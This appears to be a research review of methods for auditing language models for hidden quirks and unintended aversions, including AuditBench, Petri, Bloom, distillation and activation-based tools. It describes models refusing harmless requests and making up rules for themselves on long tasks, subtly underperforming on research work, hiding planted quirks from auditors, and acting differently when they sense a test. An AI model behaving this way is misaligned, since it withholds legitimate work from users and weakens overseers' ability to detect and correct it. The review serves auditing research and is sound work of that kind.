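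These scores are averages over all sessions, including many in which a given quality was unlikely to appear. Anthropic therefore considers them useful mainly for comparing models. A narrow taboo would barely change either these averages or an overall refusal rate. To find such a taboo, someone would have to look through individual high-scoring sessions.

Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots:

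- The scenarios differ from real use.
- Flaws in the simulated computers can reveal that the model is in a test.
- Very long tasks get limited coverage.
- The investigator plays any other AI agents, which may not behave as real ones would.
- Most sessions are in English.
- The audit does not examine subtle changes in behaviour after someone has bypassed a model's safeguards.
- Few scenarios involve impossible tasks.

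The gaps in coverage of long tasks and languages seem the most serious for finding taboos. Anthropic's spokesperson blamed some of Claude's overcaution on rules Claude had made for itself during long tasks, and it would have little chance to make such rules in short sessions. A model could also discuss a subject freely in English but refuse to discuss it in another language.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft of its assessment. The review pointed out that the list left out some known gaps, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations. Narrow taboos present the same problem unless investigators already have some idea where to look.

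Models can also change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Anthropic looked for internal signs that this awareness had shaped a choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for the older Mythos 5.1. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little indication of how the choices changed. Such awareness could make aversions look stronger or weaker, since a model might refuse more if it thought the testers were looking for harmful answers and less if it thought they were looking for needless refusals.

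### Petri and Bloom

Outside researchers can run similar audits with Petri, an open tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic built it because models have too many possible behaviours for people to test by hand. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an expanded set of 181 scenarios and a filter that makes the investigator rewrite implausible messages. The filter and more realistic scenarios together reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. However, the added realism also made opportunities to misbehave less conspicuous, and some models overlooked them.

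Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that researchers can now adjust the investigator and the model under test separately. Anthropic explains that an add-on called Dish can run tests with the system prompt and surrounding software from real use. This should help investigators separate a model's own aversions from those introduced by the product around it. For example, they could run Codex with and without its instruction not to mention goblins.

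Petri 3.0 also includes Bloom, a tool for measuring a behaviour that researchers already suspect. Bloom's models work out what the behaviour would look like, write scenarios that might bring it out, act them out with the model under test, and score the results. For a suspected aversion to real estate, Bloom could write 100 situations involving property and report how often the model avoided the subject. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best judge model's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. The tool also distinguished nine of ten models with planted quirks from their ordinary counterparts.

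According to Bloom's automatic summary, an unaltered Claude model did subtly worse research work, without refusing outright, in 14% of scenarios designed to test for this. If that figure covers one set of 50 scenarios, it represents only seven cases. The judge could also have mistaken ordinary errors for reluctance, and Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is poorly suited to checking whether technical work is correct. Still, counting refusals would miss this kind of aversion.

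The three methods find and check possible aversions differently:

| Method | Source of candidates | How it confirms them | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal crawler | Topics the model names | Six requests on each topic | Taboos the model cannot name, and avoidance without refusal |
| Petri and Anthropic's own audit | Scenario descriptions, and whatever the investigator tries | A judge's scores and the transcripts | Narrow taboos outside the scenarios |
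| Bloom | A behaviour the researcher describes | Its frequency across many new scenarios | Aversions nobody suspected |

The crawler and Petri are therefore most useful for finding possible aversions, and Bloom for estimating how common a suspected aversion is. None of them is ideal for identifying the exact cue that triggers one. Bloom's usual scenarios vary in many ways at once, so researchers who want to change a single word should write the prompts themselves. Bloom can run these fixed prompts if each test is a single question and answer.

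### Taboos a model cannot report

The crawler finds only topics that the model can name. Rager and colleagues point out that a model may refuse a topic consistently without having learned that the topic is off limits. Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests but need not teach it to describe what those requests have in common. A crawl that starts from "a sensitive topic" is also unlikely to reach a subject that nobody considers sensitive, such as property adverts.

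Outsiders also have less access to prefilling than they used to. Rager and colleagues could prefill answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Anthropic does not generally let outside users do this with Claude Opus 4.6 or later models. The services for OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models did not support prefilling at the time of the study. Outsiders can now use the crawler mainly on models they can download.

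The refusal test itself works on any model, including one that cannot report its own taboos. Investigators could take 10,000 topics from the index of an encyclopedia and try two harmless requests on each, adding four more only when the model refused at least one. If the model refused 1% of requests by chance, this would take about 21,000 requests. It would catch every listed topic that the model always refuses.

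*Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) describes another way to generate candidates without asking a model about itself. The method uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which style instructions change its writing in similar ways, then looks for cases where people expect something different. For example, asking the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to be "enthusiastic" made its writing more dishonest 97% of the time. The method also looks for instructions that lack an expected effect, such as when asking for a "thorough" answer doesn't make it more detailed. Some of these gaps could point to things the model avoids, although the method covers only descriptive phrases, not topics in general.

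### Auditors with the same blind spots

Anthropic investigated Mythos 5.1 using its predecessor, Mythos 5, and a version of Mythos 5 without safety training. Mythos 5 was also the judge. If the old and new models share an aversion, Mythos 5 might never raise the subject, or might refuse to write a request about it. As the judge, it might rate a needless refusal as reasonable. The version without safety training should be less likely to refuse to write requests, but it may share any aversions that came from pretraining, and it does not correct the judge's errors.

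There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Gupta and colleagues found that results can depend heavily on which model is the investigator. One of their planted quirks made a model increasingly peppy during a conversation. With GPT-5 as the investigator, the altered model scored only about one point higher for this behaviour than the ordinary model. With the other investigators, the gap was about six points. This shows that investigators can miss different things, but it doesn't show that models from the same family miss the same things. Jones and colleagues raise a similar concern that judges might accept dishonest writing as properly enthusiastic.

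Using models from several companies should help. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used its own and OpenAI's models as investigators and added a Google model as a judge. But some aversions are common to many developers' models. All 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to avoid questions with unwelcome answers, so a mixed panel might overlook that avoidance too. If three judges each miss half of all needless refusals, all three will miss only one in eight when their errors are independent, but still half when they miss the same ones.

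People can check for this by reading a random sample of the sessions the judges considered normal. Reading only the suspicious sessions would reveal false alarms but not missed aversions. If careful readers found no needless avoidance in 300 randomly chosen normal sessions, they could be 95% confident that the judges had missed it in fewer than about 1% of such sessions. Finding aversions to subjects the investigator never raised would still require test requests from another source, such as real users.

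## Tests of audit methods on models with planted quirks

Few released models come with a list of trained behaviours to check an audit against, like the 36 trained refusals that Rager and colleagues used to test their crawler. Researchers therefore plant quirks by deliberately training an unusual behaviour into a model, then test whether an auditor who doesn't know the quirk can find it.

This approach began with *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models and to conceal that it did so. They then asked teams of people to find the concealed behavior. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But each person can take part in such a test only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer.

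### The AuditBench models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an investigator model, which can repeat an audit any number of times. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to examine, each with one of 14 planted quirks. One quirk makes the model flatter every user, another makes it subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third makes it defend the dignity of inanimate objects. The animal welfare quirk is the closest to an aversion, because it makes the model withhold information from users who might harm animals.

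The researchers planted each quirk in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the quirk, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the quirk as a research finding about a fictional model called PRISM-4. When told that it was PRISM-4, Llama behaved as the documents described.

Many of these models readily admitted their quirks, so the researchers trained them not to. They used an automated attacker to extract confessions and had another model rewrite the answers without the admissions. They trained half of the models only to imitate good answers, including the rewritten ones. They trained the other half to avoid the original confessions as well, using KTO, a method that learns from both good and bad examples. Combining 14 quirks with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession produced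 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the quirk. An audit succeeded if a judge model matched any of the ten guesses to the actual quirk. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the quirk |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
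| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three techniques, without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the investigator receives all the answers. In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. In a second technique, the model writes what a user might say next, which can reveal what kind of conversation it saw in training. One quirk makes a model give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Chat alone rarely revealed this quirk, but when the models wrote the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed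 this up and identified the quirk in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

The techniques were better than ordinary chat only when the investigator was given generated prompts and didn't have to write its own. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. When it could prefill answers, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

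Extra evidence could even distract investigators. Those that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and many of them pursued suspicions from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found the habit of deferring to mistaken users more often (in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17) but the animal welfare quirk less often (37 of 64, compared with 60). Someone looking for an unexpected aversion might therefore let the investigator explore before showing it earlier results.

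### Documents and demonstrations

The way the researchers planted a quirk mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and then had the milder training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from demonstrations and then had KTO training. On that hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 224 audits per tool.

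Text completion worked especially well on the document-trained models, where it found the quirk in 86.6% of audits after the milder training and 82.6% after KTO. These models may just be reciting their training documents. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined 18,584 completions from smaller, Qwen-based AuditBench models and found that 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model named PRISM-4's habit of offering personalised praise.

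In a sample of these leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the quirk as an established fact. Leaks with both features made up about 3% of all completions. If the Llama versions leaked at a similar rate, about three in every 100 completions would describe the quirk unprompted. Independent researchers who commented on the post reported that a tool for finding such leaks identified 73% of AuditBench quirks on average, and nearly all of those planted with documents.

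The high success rates on document-trained models are probably a poor guide to how well audits find unintended aversions, since an unintended aversion is very unlikely to come with thousands of documents describing it. The results on demonstration-trained models are a better guide, because a model that has seen thousands of refusals of a certain kind has also learned from demonstrations.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

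An ordinary audit has to find a prompt that triggers the quirk. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) avoid this search in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* by measuring how readily a model learns the suspected behaviour. If a model already does something in rare circumstances, a small change should be enough to make it do it everywhere.

The method has four steps:

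1. Write a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Fine-tune the model on them briefly, changing only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters.
3. Have a judge score how strongly the behaviour appears on new prompts, and divide this by the score the model reaches when all the trainable parameters can change: R(p) = e(p) / e(1).
4. Repeat this with another model, or with a behaviour that nobody suspects, and compare the results.

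If p, the fraction of parameters that can change, is too low, no model learns anything, and if it is too high, every model learns the behaviour. Values of p between 3% and 25% usually worked best.

Kane and colleagues planted five behaviours, such as ignoring obvious risks, in small Qwen models. The models misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. With ten kinds of prompting attack, the researchers could not distinguish these models from controls that always behaved well. But when they trained 5% of the parameters in each model and its control on examples of the hidden behaviour, all five models learned it faster than their controls.

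Before trying the method on AuditBench, the researchers checked whether the planted quirks were present. They screened 13 of the Qwen versions, all trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, against preregistered criteria. A model had to show its quirk on more than 50% of prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% interval for the difference between its rate and ordinary Qwen's had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. The flattery, self-promotion and pro-Russia models were among those that failed.

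An auditor who misses a planted quirk has not necessarily done a bad job if the quirk hardly ever appears. The screening by Kane and colleagues does not directly undermine the main AuditBench results, which come from the Llama versions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every Llama version showed its quirk more strongly than ordinary Llama. However, Kane and colleagues used a much stricter test, which some of the Llama quirks might also fail.

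The method separated all seven remaining models from ordinary Qwen, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the parameters could change. The examples didn't have to match the quirk exactly. For the model that was sceptical of AI laws, the researchers used answers that dismissed safety checks inside AI companies. But they tested only the seven clearest cases, so they learned little about how the method handles weak quirks.

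They also tried it on unplanted behaviours. In an earlier search, other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trainable, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two.

This is encouraging, but false claims about code may be easier for any model to learn. Safety training has presumably made Qwen less likely to recommend drugs, and dividing by e(1) only partly corrects for such differences. A test on Google's Gemma 3 is more convincing. Gemma tends to express distress after several turns of a difficult conversation, and training it to do so openly took fewer parameters than training two other models on the same examples.

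To test for an aversion to real estate, a developer could write 200 examples of a model making excuses to avoid property adverts, and another 200 about furniture adverts. If the model learned the first set much more easily, and other models did not, this would be good evidence of an existing reluctance. But the developer must already suspect the aversion, and the method does not show which prompts trigger it in ordinary use. Kane and colleagues have also not established how often the method raises false alarms or misses real behaviours.

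### Distillation for incrimination

Another approach is to question a copy of the model that is worse at hiding its quirk. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested whether a student would learn the teacher's quirk faster than it learned to hide that quirk.

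They began with the 14 document-trained AuditBench models that had the milder training against confession. Each teacher answered ordinary requests from the Alpaca collection. An unaltered Llama 3.3 70B then learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 20 likeliest tokens at each point in an answer. If p_k is the teacher's probability for token k, q_k is the student's, and the 20 values of p_k add up to s, the loss at that point is

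−Σ p_k log q_k − (1 − s) log(1 − Σ q_k).

The first term trains the student to match the teacher on the 20 tokens, and the second trains it to assign the right total probability to all the others. Finally, the researchers asked each student 50 questions, such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?", four times each and counted how often it described the quirk.

| Instructions during questioning | Teachers confessing | Students confessing |
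|---|---|---|
| Identity as PRISM-4 only | 4% | 16% |
| Encouragement to be honest | 7% | 40% |
| Direct pressure to name a goal | 22% | 65% |

The student figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best of many checkpoints saved during training, while each teacher was tested only once. A control experiment suggests that this selection explains little of the gap. Students of a teacher with no planted quirk were scored in the same way under direct pressure. For each of 12 of the 14 quirks, they appeared to confess at most 1.5% of the time. The rate was 16.5% for each of the other two, which involve self-promotion and emotional attachment.

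Much of the transfer seems to be subliminal: the student learns a trait from text that doesn't visibly show it. One quirk makes a model peppier as a conversation goes on, which single answers cannot show. Students of that model still described the quirk in over 80% of their answers under direct pressure, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. In a separate run, removing every training answer that showed a quirk did not significantly change how often students confessed.

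The method's success depends heavily on the choice of teacher and student. Students based on a smaller Llama model confessed only 18% of the time under direct pressure, slightly less than the teachers. With KTO-trained teachers, even the large students confessed only 7% of the time. Prasanna and colleagues think the most likely reason is that KTO left those teachers less aware of their own quirks, though the teachers may also have passed on a stronger tendency to conceal them.

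The researchers chose document-trained teachers because such models can describe their quirks when nothing discourages them. Models trained on demonstrations mostly could not do so reliably, even before any training against confession. A model that acquired an aversion from examples of refusals may likewise be unable to describe it, which would be a serious problem for finding unintended aversions.

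### False alarms and base rates

An AuditBench investigator knows there is a quirk to find, and it can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. If each successful audit contained one correct guess, only 5.8% of all guesses would be right, even with the best tool. This is acceptable for comparing tools, but a developer who investigated every guess would waste a lot of time.

In a more realistic test, Prasanna and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 randomly chosen answers from a model, without a list of possible quirks, and allowed it to conclude that there was no quirk. With three answers obtained under direct pressure, Claude identified at least the topic of the quirk 78% of the time for students and 38% for teachers. With 50 answers, it gave an exact description of the quirk more often for teachers (62%) than for students (49%). Students' answers reveal the topic quickly, but they are a less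 reliable guide to when and how the quirk appears.

The auditor was much worse at recognising a model without a quirk. Given 50 answers from ordinary Llama under direct pressure, it correctly reported no quirk only 8% of the time, and 18% of the time for the student of the teacher with no planted quirk. Under the two gentler prompts, it correctly reported no quirk in ordinary Llama about half the time. Most of the false alarms described a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which Llama tended to make up when pressed to name a goal. A developer could learn to discount that answer, but other models might make up a different one.

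False alarms matter most when quirks are rare, as in the earlier example of screening 1,000 topics. Suppose that 5% of models have a given quirk, and that an audit catches 60% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of clean models (all three numbers are invented). Of 1,000 models, 50 have the quirk and the audit flags 30 of those. It also flags 95 of the 950 clean ones. Only 30 of the 125 alarms, or 24%, are true. In general, if a share b of models have the quirk, and the audit catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are true is

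b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f).

If f were about 50%, as it was for the blind auditor on ordinary Llama under the gentler prompts, only about 9% of alarms would be true even if the audit caught every quirk. With the original 60% detection rate, f would have to be below about 3.2% for most alarms to be true. Showing that f is that low would take more than 90 clean models with no false alarms, by the formula given earlier for tests that find no refusals. AuditBench has no clean models among its targets, and Prasanna and colleagues tested only two. Adding many more clean models would be one of the most useful improvements to these benchmarks.

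### Planted and natural quirks

Natural aversions are probably weaker than most planted quirks, which makes them harder to find. If a quirk appears in half of the relevant answers, an investigator who asks five relevant questions has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. If an aversion affects 5% of relevant answers, the chance is 23%, and even then the investigator could dismiss a single odd refusal as an accident.

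On the other hand, developers don't train a model to deny an aversion they don't know about, so AuditBench's training against confession makes its quirks harder to find in a way that doesn't apply to natural ones. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes model organisms (models built to show a fault) that are meant to be as hard as possible for safety methods from those whose faults emerge in realistic training. Both kinds are useful, but success rates on the first are poor estimates of success rates on the second.

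Planting a quirk can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit's result. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The models' original training had taught them to answer only "yes" or "no", so one gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision, which made the rule harder to discover. The leaking AuditBench models have the opposite problem. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that leading commercial models are much more consistent than narrowly fine-tuned models, which often contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly. A narrowly fine-tuned model may therefore lack the stable tendency that an aversion requires.

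The method used to plant a quirk can affect how easy it is to detect, even when the quirk is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models, including a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the preference data from the model's original training, and quirks planted this way were often among the hardest to detect from the model's internal activity. The researchers tested chat-based investigators in less depth, so it is unclear whether those would have as much trouble.

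A better test for unintended aversions could use models like those in *Refuse without Refusal*. In that paper, stock refusals attached to one word, such as "shoot", made a model answer fewer harmless prompts containing the word. Auditors would receive several such models, along with controls whose stock refusals were spread evenly over all words. For each model, they would have to name the word or report that there was none. These aversions are fairly weak and come from ordinary safety data, and nobody has trained the models to hide them.

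Real models can also have several quirks at once, and some of the AuditBench models had an extra one by accident. When Sheshadri and colleagues later checked the investigators' transcripts, they found that many KTO-trained models sometimes continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply. They traced this to a mistake in the training data, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An investigator that reported this behaviour in the original models would have correctly identified an unintended quirk, but its guess would have been counted as wrong.

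## What a model's internal activity shows about refusals and quirks

Most methods of finding aversions use only what a model writes. Someone who has the model's parameters can also record the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, usually thousands long, called an activation. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers, such as raising the first by 3 and lowering the second by 4. Multiplying an activation by a direction, number by number, and adding up the results gives a score for how far the activation lies along that direction.

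### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and calculated

r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions).

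They did this at every layer and at each of the few tokens between the instruction and the answer. They then used separate prompts to pick the candidate that most strongly controlled refusal.

Adding r to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B normally lists the health benefits of yoga when asked, but with r added it declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When the researchers erased the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. So in these models the direction helps cause refusals and does not just accompany them.

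This would explain how very different cues can produce the same refusal. A refusal trigger may be a word, a topic or a sentence form, as long as it pushes the activation along r. Several weak cues could also add up. Suppose a model refuses when the score passes 10. A borderline request scores 8, and the phrase "for AI safety research" adds 3. The phrase would tip the borderline request into refusal but leave a recipe request with a score of 1 unaffected. (The numbers are invented.)

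The yoga refusal also shows how misleading a model's stated reasons can be, since the researchers had caused it themselves.

The score could reveal aversions too weak for a refusal test to detect. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a model refuses any advert that scores more than three standard deviations above the furniture average, which is about 0.13% of furniture adverts. If property adverts score half a standard deviation higher on average, the model will refuse about 0.6% of them. With 200 adverts of each kind, a tester would expect about one refusal at most in either group, too few to tell the groups apart. The difference in average score, however, would be about five times its standard error. A behavioural test would still be needed to show that the higher score matters to users.

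### Several kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later found more variety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, they calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and harmless XSTest prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

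These similarities are hard to interpret because most of the directions are computed by subtracting the same harmless average. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and the harmless average were all equally far apart, the two refusal directions would be 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing special in common.

The effects on behaviour are more informative. Across the three models tested, adding a direction increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts in 32 of 33 cases. The exception was the direction from incomplete questions, which barely changed either rate in a Qwen model. The style of refusal varied with the direction. The one from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the one from XSTest produced warnings about safety or the law. Most of the published rates come from settings so strong that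 the models refused nearly everything, which could hide smaller differences. Even so, the style of a refusal may be a clue to its cause. If a model declines property adverts by claiming not to understand them, the cause is probably not a false alarm about harm.

### Refusal before safety training

Models may acquire much of this mechanism in pretraining. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which had not been trained for chat. The base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B and a small Qwen model, the direction from the chat version also controlled refusal in the base model.

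ChatGPT's refusals may have leaked into these two models' training data. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained mostly on text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the harmful requests. But its refusals were blunter than its chat version's, and the directions did not transfer as well. Commenters added that developers of newer base models often filter the pretraining text or include text written by other models. Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public text collection, refused only 13%.

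If safety training mostly strengthens an existing refusal mechanism, an unintended aversion may just be a new link between a harmless cue and that mechanism. Investigators who compare a model before and after safety training should therefore look for changes in what triggers refusal as well as for new features.

### False refusals inside the network

Chen and colleagues examined where a network stops distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes. They recorded Llama 2's activations on 300 prompts of each kind and plotted them layer by layer. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the two groups were distinguishable at layer 13 of 32 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. A larger version showed the same pattern.

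The model may therefore represent the difference partway through and then fail to use it. But such a plot shows only two or three of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so groups that overlap there may be far apart in the others. Training a simple classifier on each layer's activations would be a better test.

The choice of layers also affected how well Chen and colleagues' repair, GOAL, worked. The model answered 77% of OR-Bench's hard set when they trained layers 12 to 22, 62% when they trained layers 14 to 24, and 53% when they trained only layer 13. This suggests that the layers around the point of separation matter, although training a single layer also changes far fewer parameters.

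They then tested their explanation that training on harmful prompts pulls lookalikes towards refusal. Across three models and five stages of training, their condition for such a pull held for 70% to 84% of lookalikes, compared with at most about half if the training updates had no consistent relationship. But the predicted strength of the pull was only weakly related to how far a training step moved the model towards refusing each prompt. The rank correlations were 0.24 to 0.37, so the prediction accounts for only roughly 6% to 14% of the variation in ranks.

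Recognising harm and writing a refusal can also be separate processes. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harmful and harmless prompts differed most at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal kept growing into the late layers. The cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions never exceeded 0.10. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10, its effect on refusal disappeared before the output. A direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones therefore need not cause refusals, which is why Arditi and colleagues had to test whether their candidate directions changed the model's behaviour.

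Repetitive training data may disturb activations more generally. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured the variety of words in safety responses using entropy, which is higher when words are harder to predict. The most repetitive of three safety datasets had an entropy of 9.18 bits and the other two had 10.05 and 11.11, compared with 12.05 for ordinary data. An entropy of 9.18 bits is like choosing from about 580 equally likely words, compared with about 4,200 at 12.05 bits.

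The researchers then trained versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on different mixtures of data:

| Share of safety data | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Alignment with the model trained without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 74% | 0.94 |
| 40% | 84% | 0.85 |
| 100% | 97% | 0.75 |

The last column is the cosine between one of the main directions along which activations vary in each model and the corresponding direction in the model trained without safety data. Both trends follow the share of safety data, so the table cannot show that the shift in activations causes the refusals. Even when trained without safety data, the model refused 63% of the harmless prompts, so something other than that data must explain most of its false refusals.

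Liu and colleagues added a term to the training loss to stabilise the activations, and the model's XSTest score rose from 51% to 86%. In one place, the paper describes the term as discouraging activations from varying mainly along a few directions, but the formula rewards such variation. The repair may work, but this inconsistency makes it unclear what its success shows about the cause.

### Model diffing

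To calculate a refusal direction, researchers must first choose which prompts to compare. Model diffing instead compares two models' activations on general text and looks for any differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a crosscoder, an additional network that breaks down both models' activations into features. A feature is a direction that ideally represents one idea. The method has four steps:

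1. Run both models on the same text and record activations from their middle layers. The researchers used 100 million tokens, half from general text and half from chats.
2. Train the crosscoder to reconstruct the activations from about 200 features at a time, out of roughly 131,000. Reserve some features for model A, some for model B, and let both models share the rest.
3. Have a language model read the passages that activate each exclusive feature and describe what they have in common.
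4. Strengthen or weaken the most interesting features and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

If f_i is the strength of feature i and d_i is its direction in model A, the crosscoder reconstructs model A's activation as

h_A ≈ Σ f_i d_i,

where the sum covers the shared features and those reserved for A. It does the same for B, and training reduces the squared errors of both reconstructions.

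Using this method, the researchers found a copyright refusal feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that they had not known to look for. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. When they weakened it, the model tried to produce material it would otherwise refuse, but usually made up the content.

This is good evidence that diffing can find an unsuspected refusal mechanism in a released model. It does not show that the model has an unintended aversion, because OpenAI presumably wants some caution about copyright, and the sandwich refusal appeared only after the researchers intervened. The obvious next step is to ask the unaltered model for many recipes, old poems and other harmless texts.

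Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in two Chinese models, and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. They had expected political features because of the refusal crawl by Rager and colleagues. Most features exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some useful ones did not appear in every training run. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening and then running separate checks.

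Comparing two finished models can also miss aversions they share, such as the common aversion to unwelcome truths, because the relevant feature may be among those found in both models. Comparing a model with its base model could reveal such an aversion if it arose after pretraining.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for Gemma 2 2B and found several refusal features with different triggers. One responded to a user's remark about disliking French people but not to a question about building a bomb. This fits well with the idea that separate cues feed into a common refusal mechanism.

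An older way of training crosscoders labelled 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most were also in the base model. The improved version largely avoided this error, but its features accounted for only 59% of the measured difference between the two models' predictions over whole answers, so an aversion could be in the part it missed. The improved version also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different text, which would be a serious problem if safety training mainly gives existing refusal mechanisms new triggers.

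### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A simpler comparison works well on models with narrow fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through the original and fine-tuned versions of each model. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's. They translated the difference into likely words, then added an enlarged version of it to the model's activations to see what the model would write.

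An investigator model received these results for 33 models with planted facts or behaviours. With five questions to each model, it identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. The best investigator without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. One model had learned to love cats from lists of numbers, which would have been little help to read. The investigator with the results identified this liking without asking any questions.

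The traces seem to be specific to narrow training. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace, and adding unrelated text to the narrow fine-tuning data removed most of the trace there. The method could help a company check a model that a contractor has fine-tuned on one kind of document, but it would probably miss an aversion that arose from a small part of a large safety dataset.

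Newer crosscoders handle narrow fine-tuning better than earlier ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested one on ten models with planted changes and found features that caused the new behaviours. The crosscoder did about as well as simpler methods that do not use learned features. Internal tools do not always help an auditor. In AuditBench, pushing a model's internal state towards honesty led to fewer successful audits than ordinary chat.

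### Access

All these methods require a model's parameters, and comparing a model before and after training requires the parameters of both versions. Outsiders therefore cannot use them on closed models such as Claude, but developers can use them throughout training. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviour related to test awareness emerged.

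Outsiders can still use open models to decide what to test in closed ones. The copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B, for example, is a reason to ask ChatGPT for a wide range of recipes and old poems. Outsiders would then have to judge ChatGPT by its answers, with the usual problems of counting refusals.
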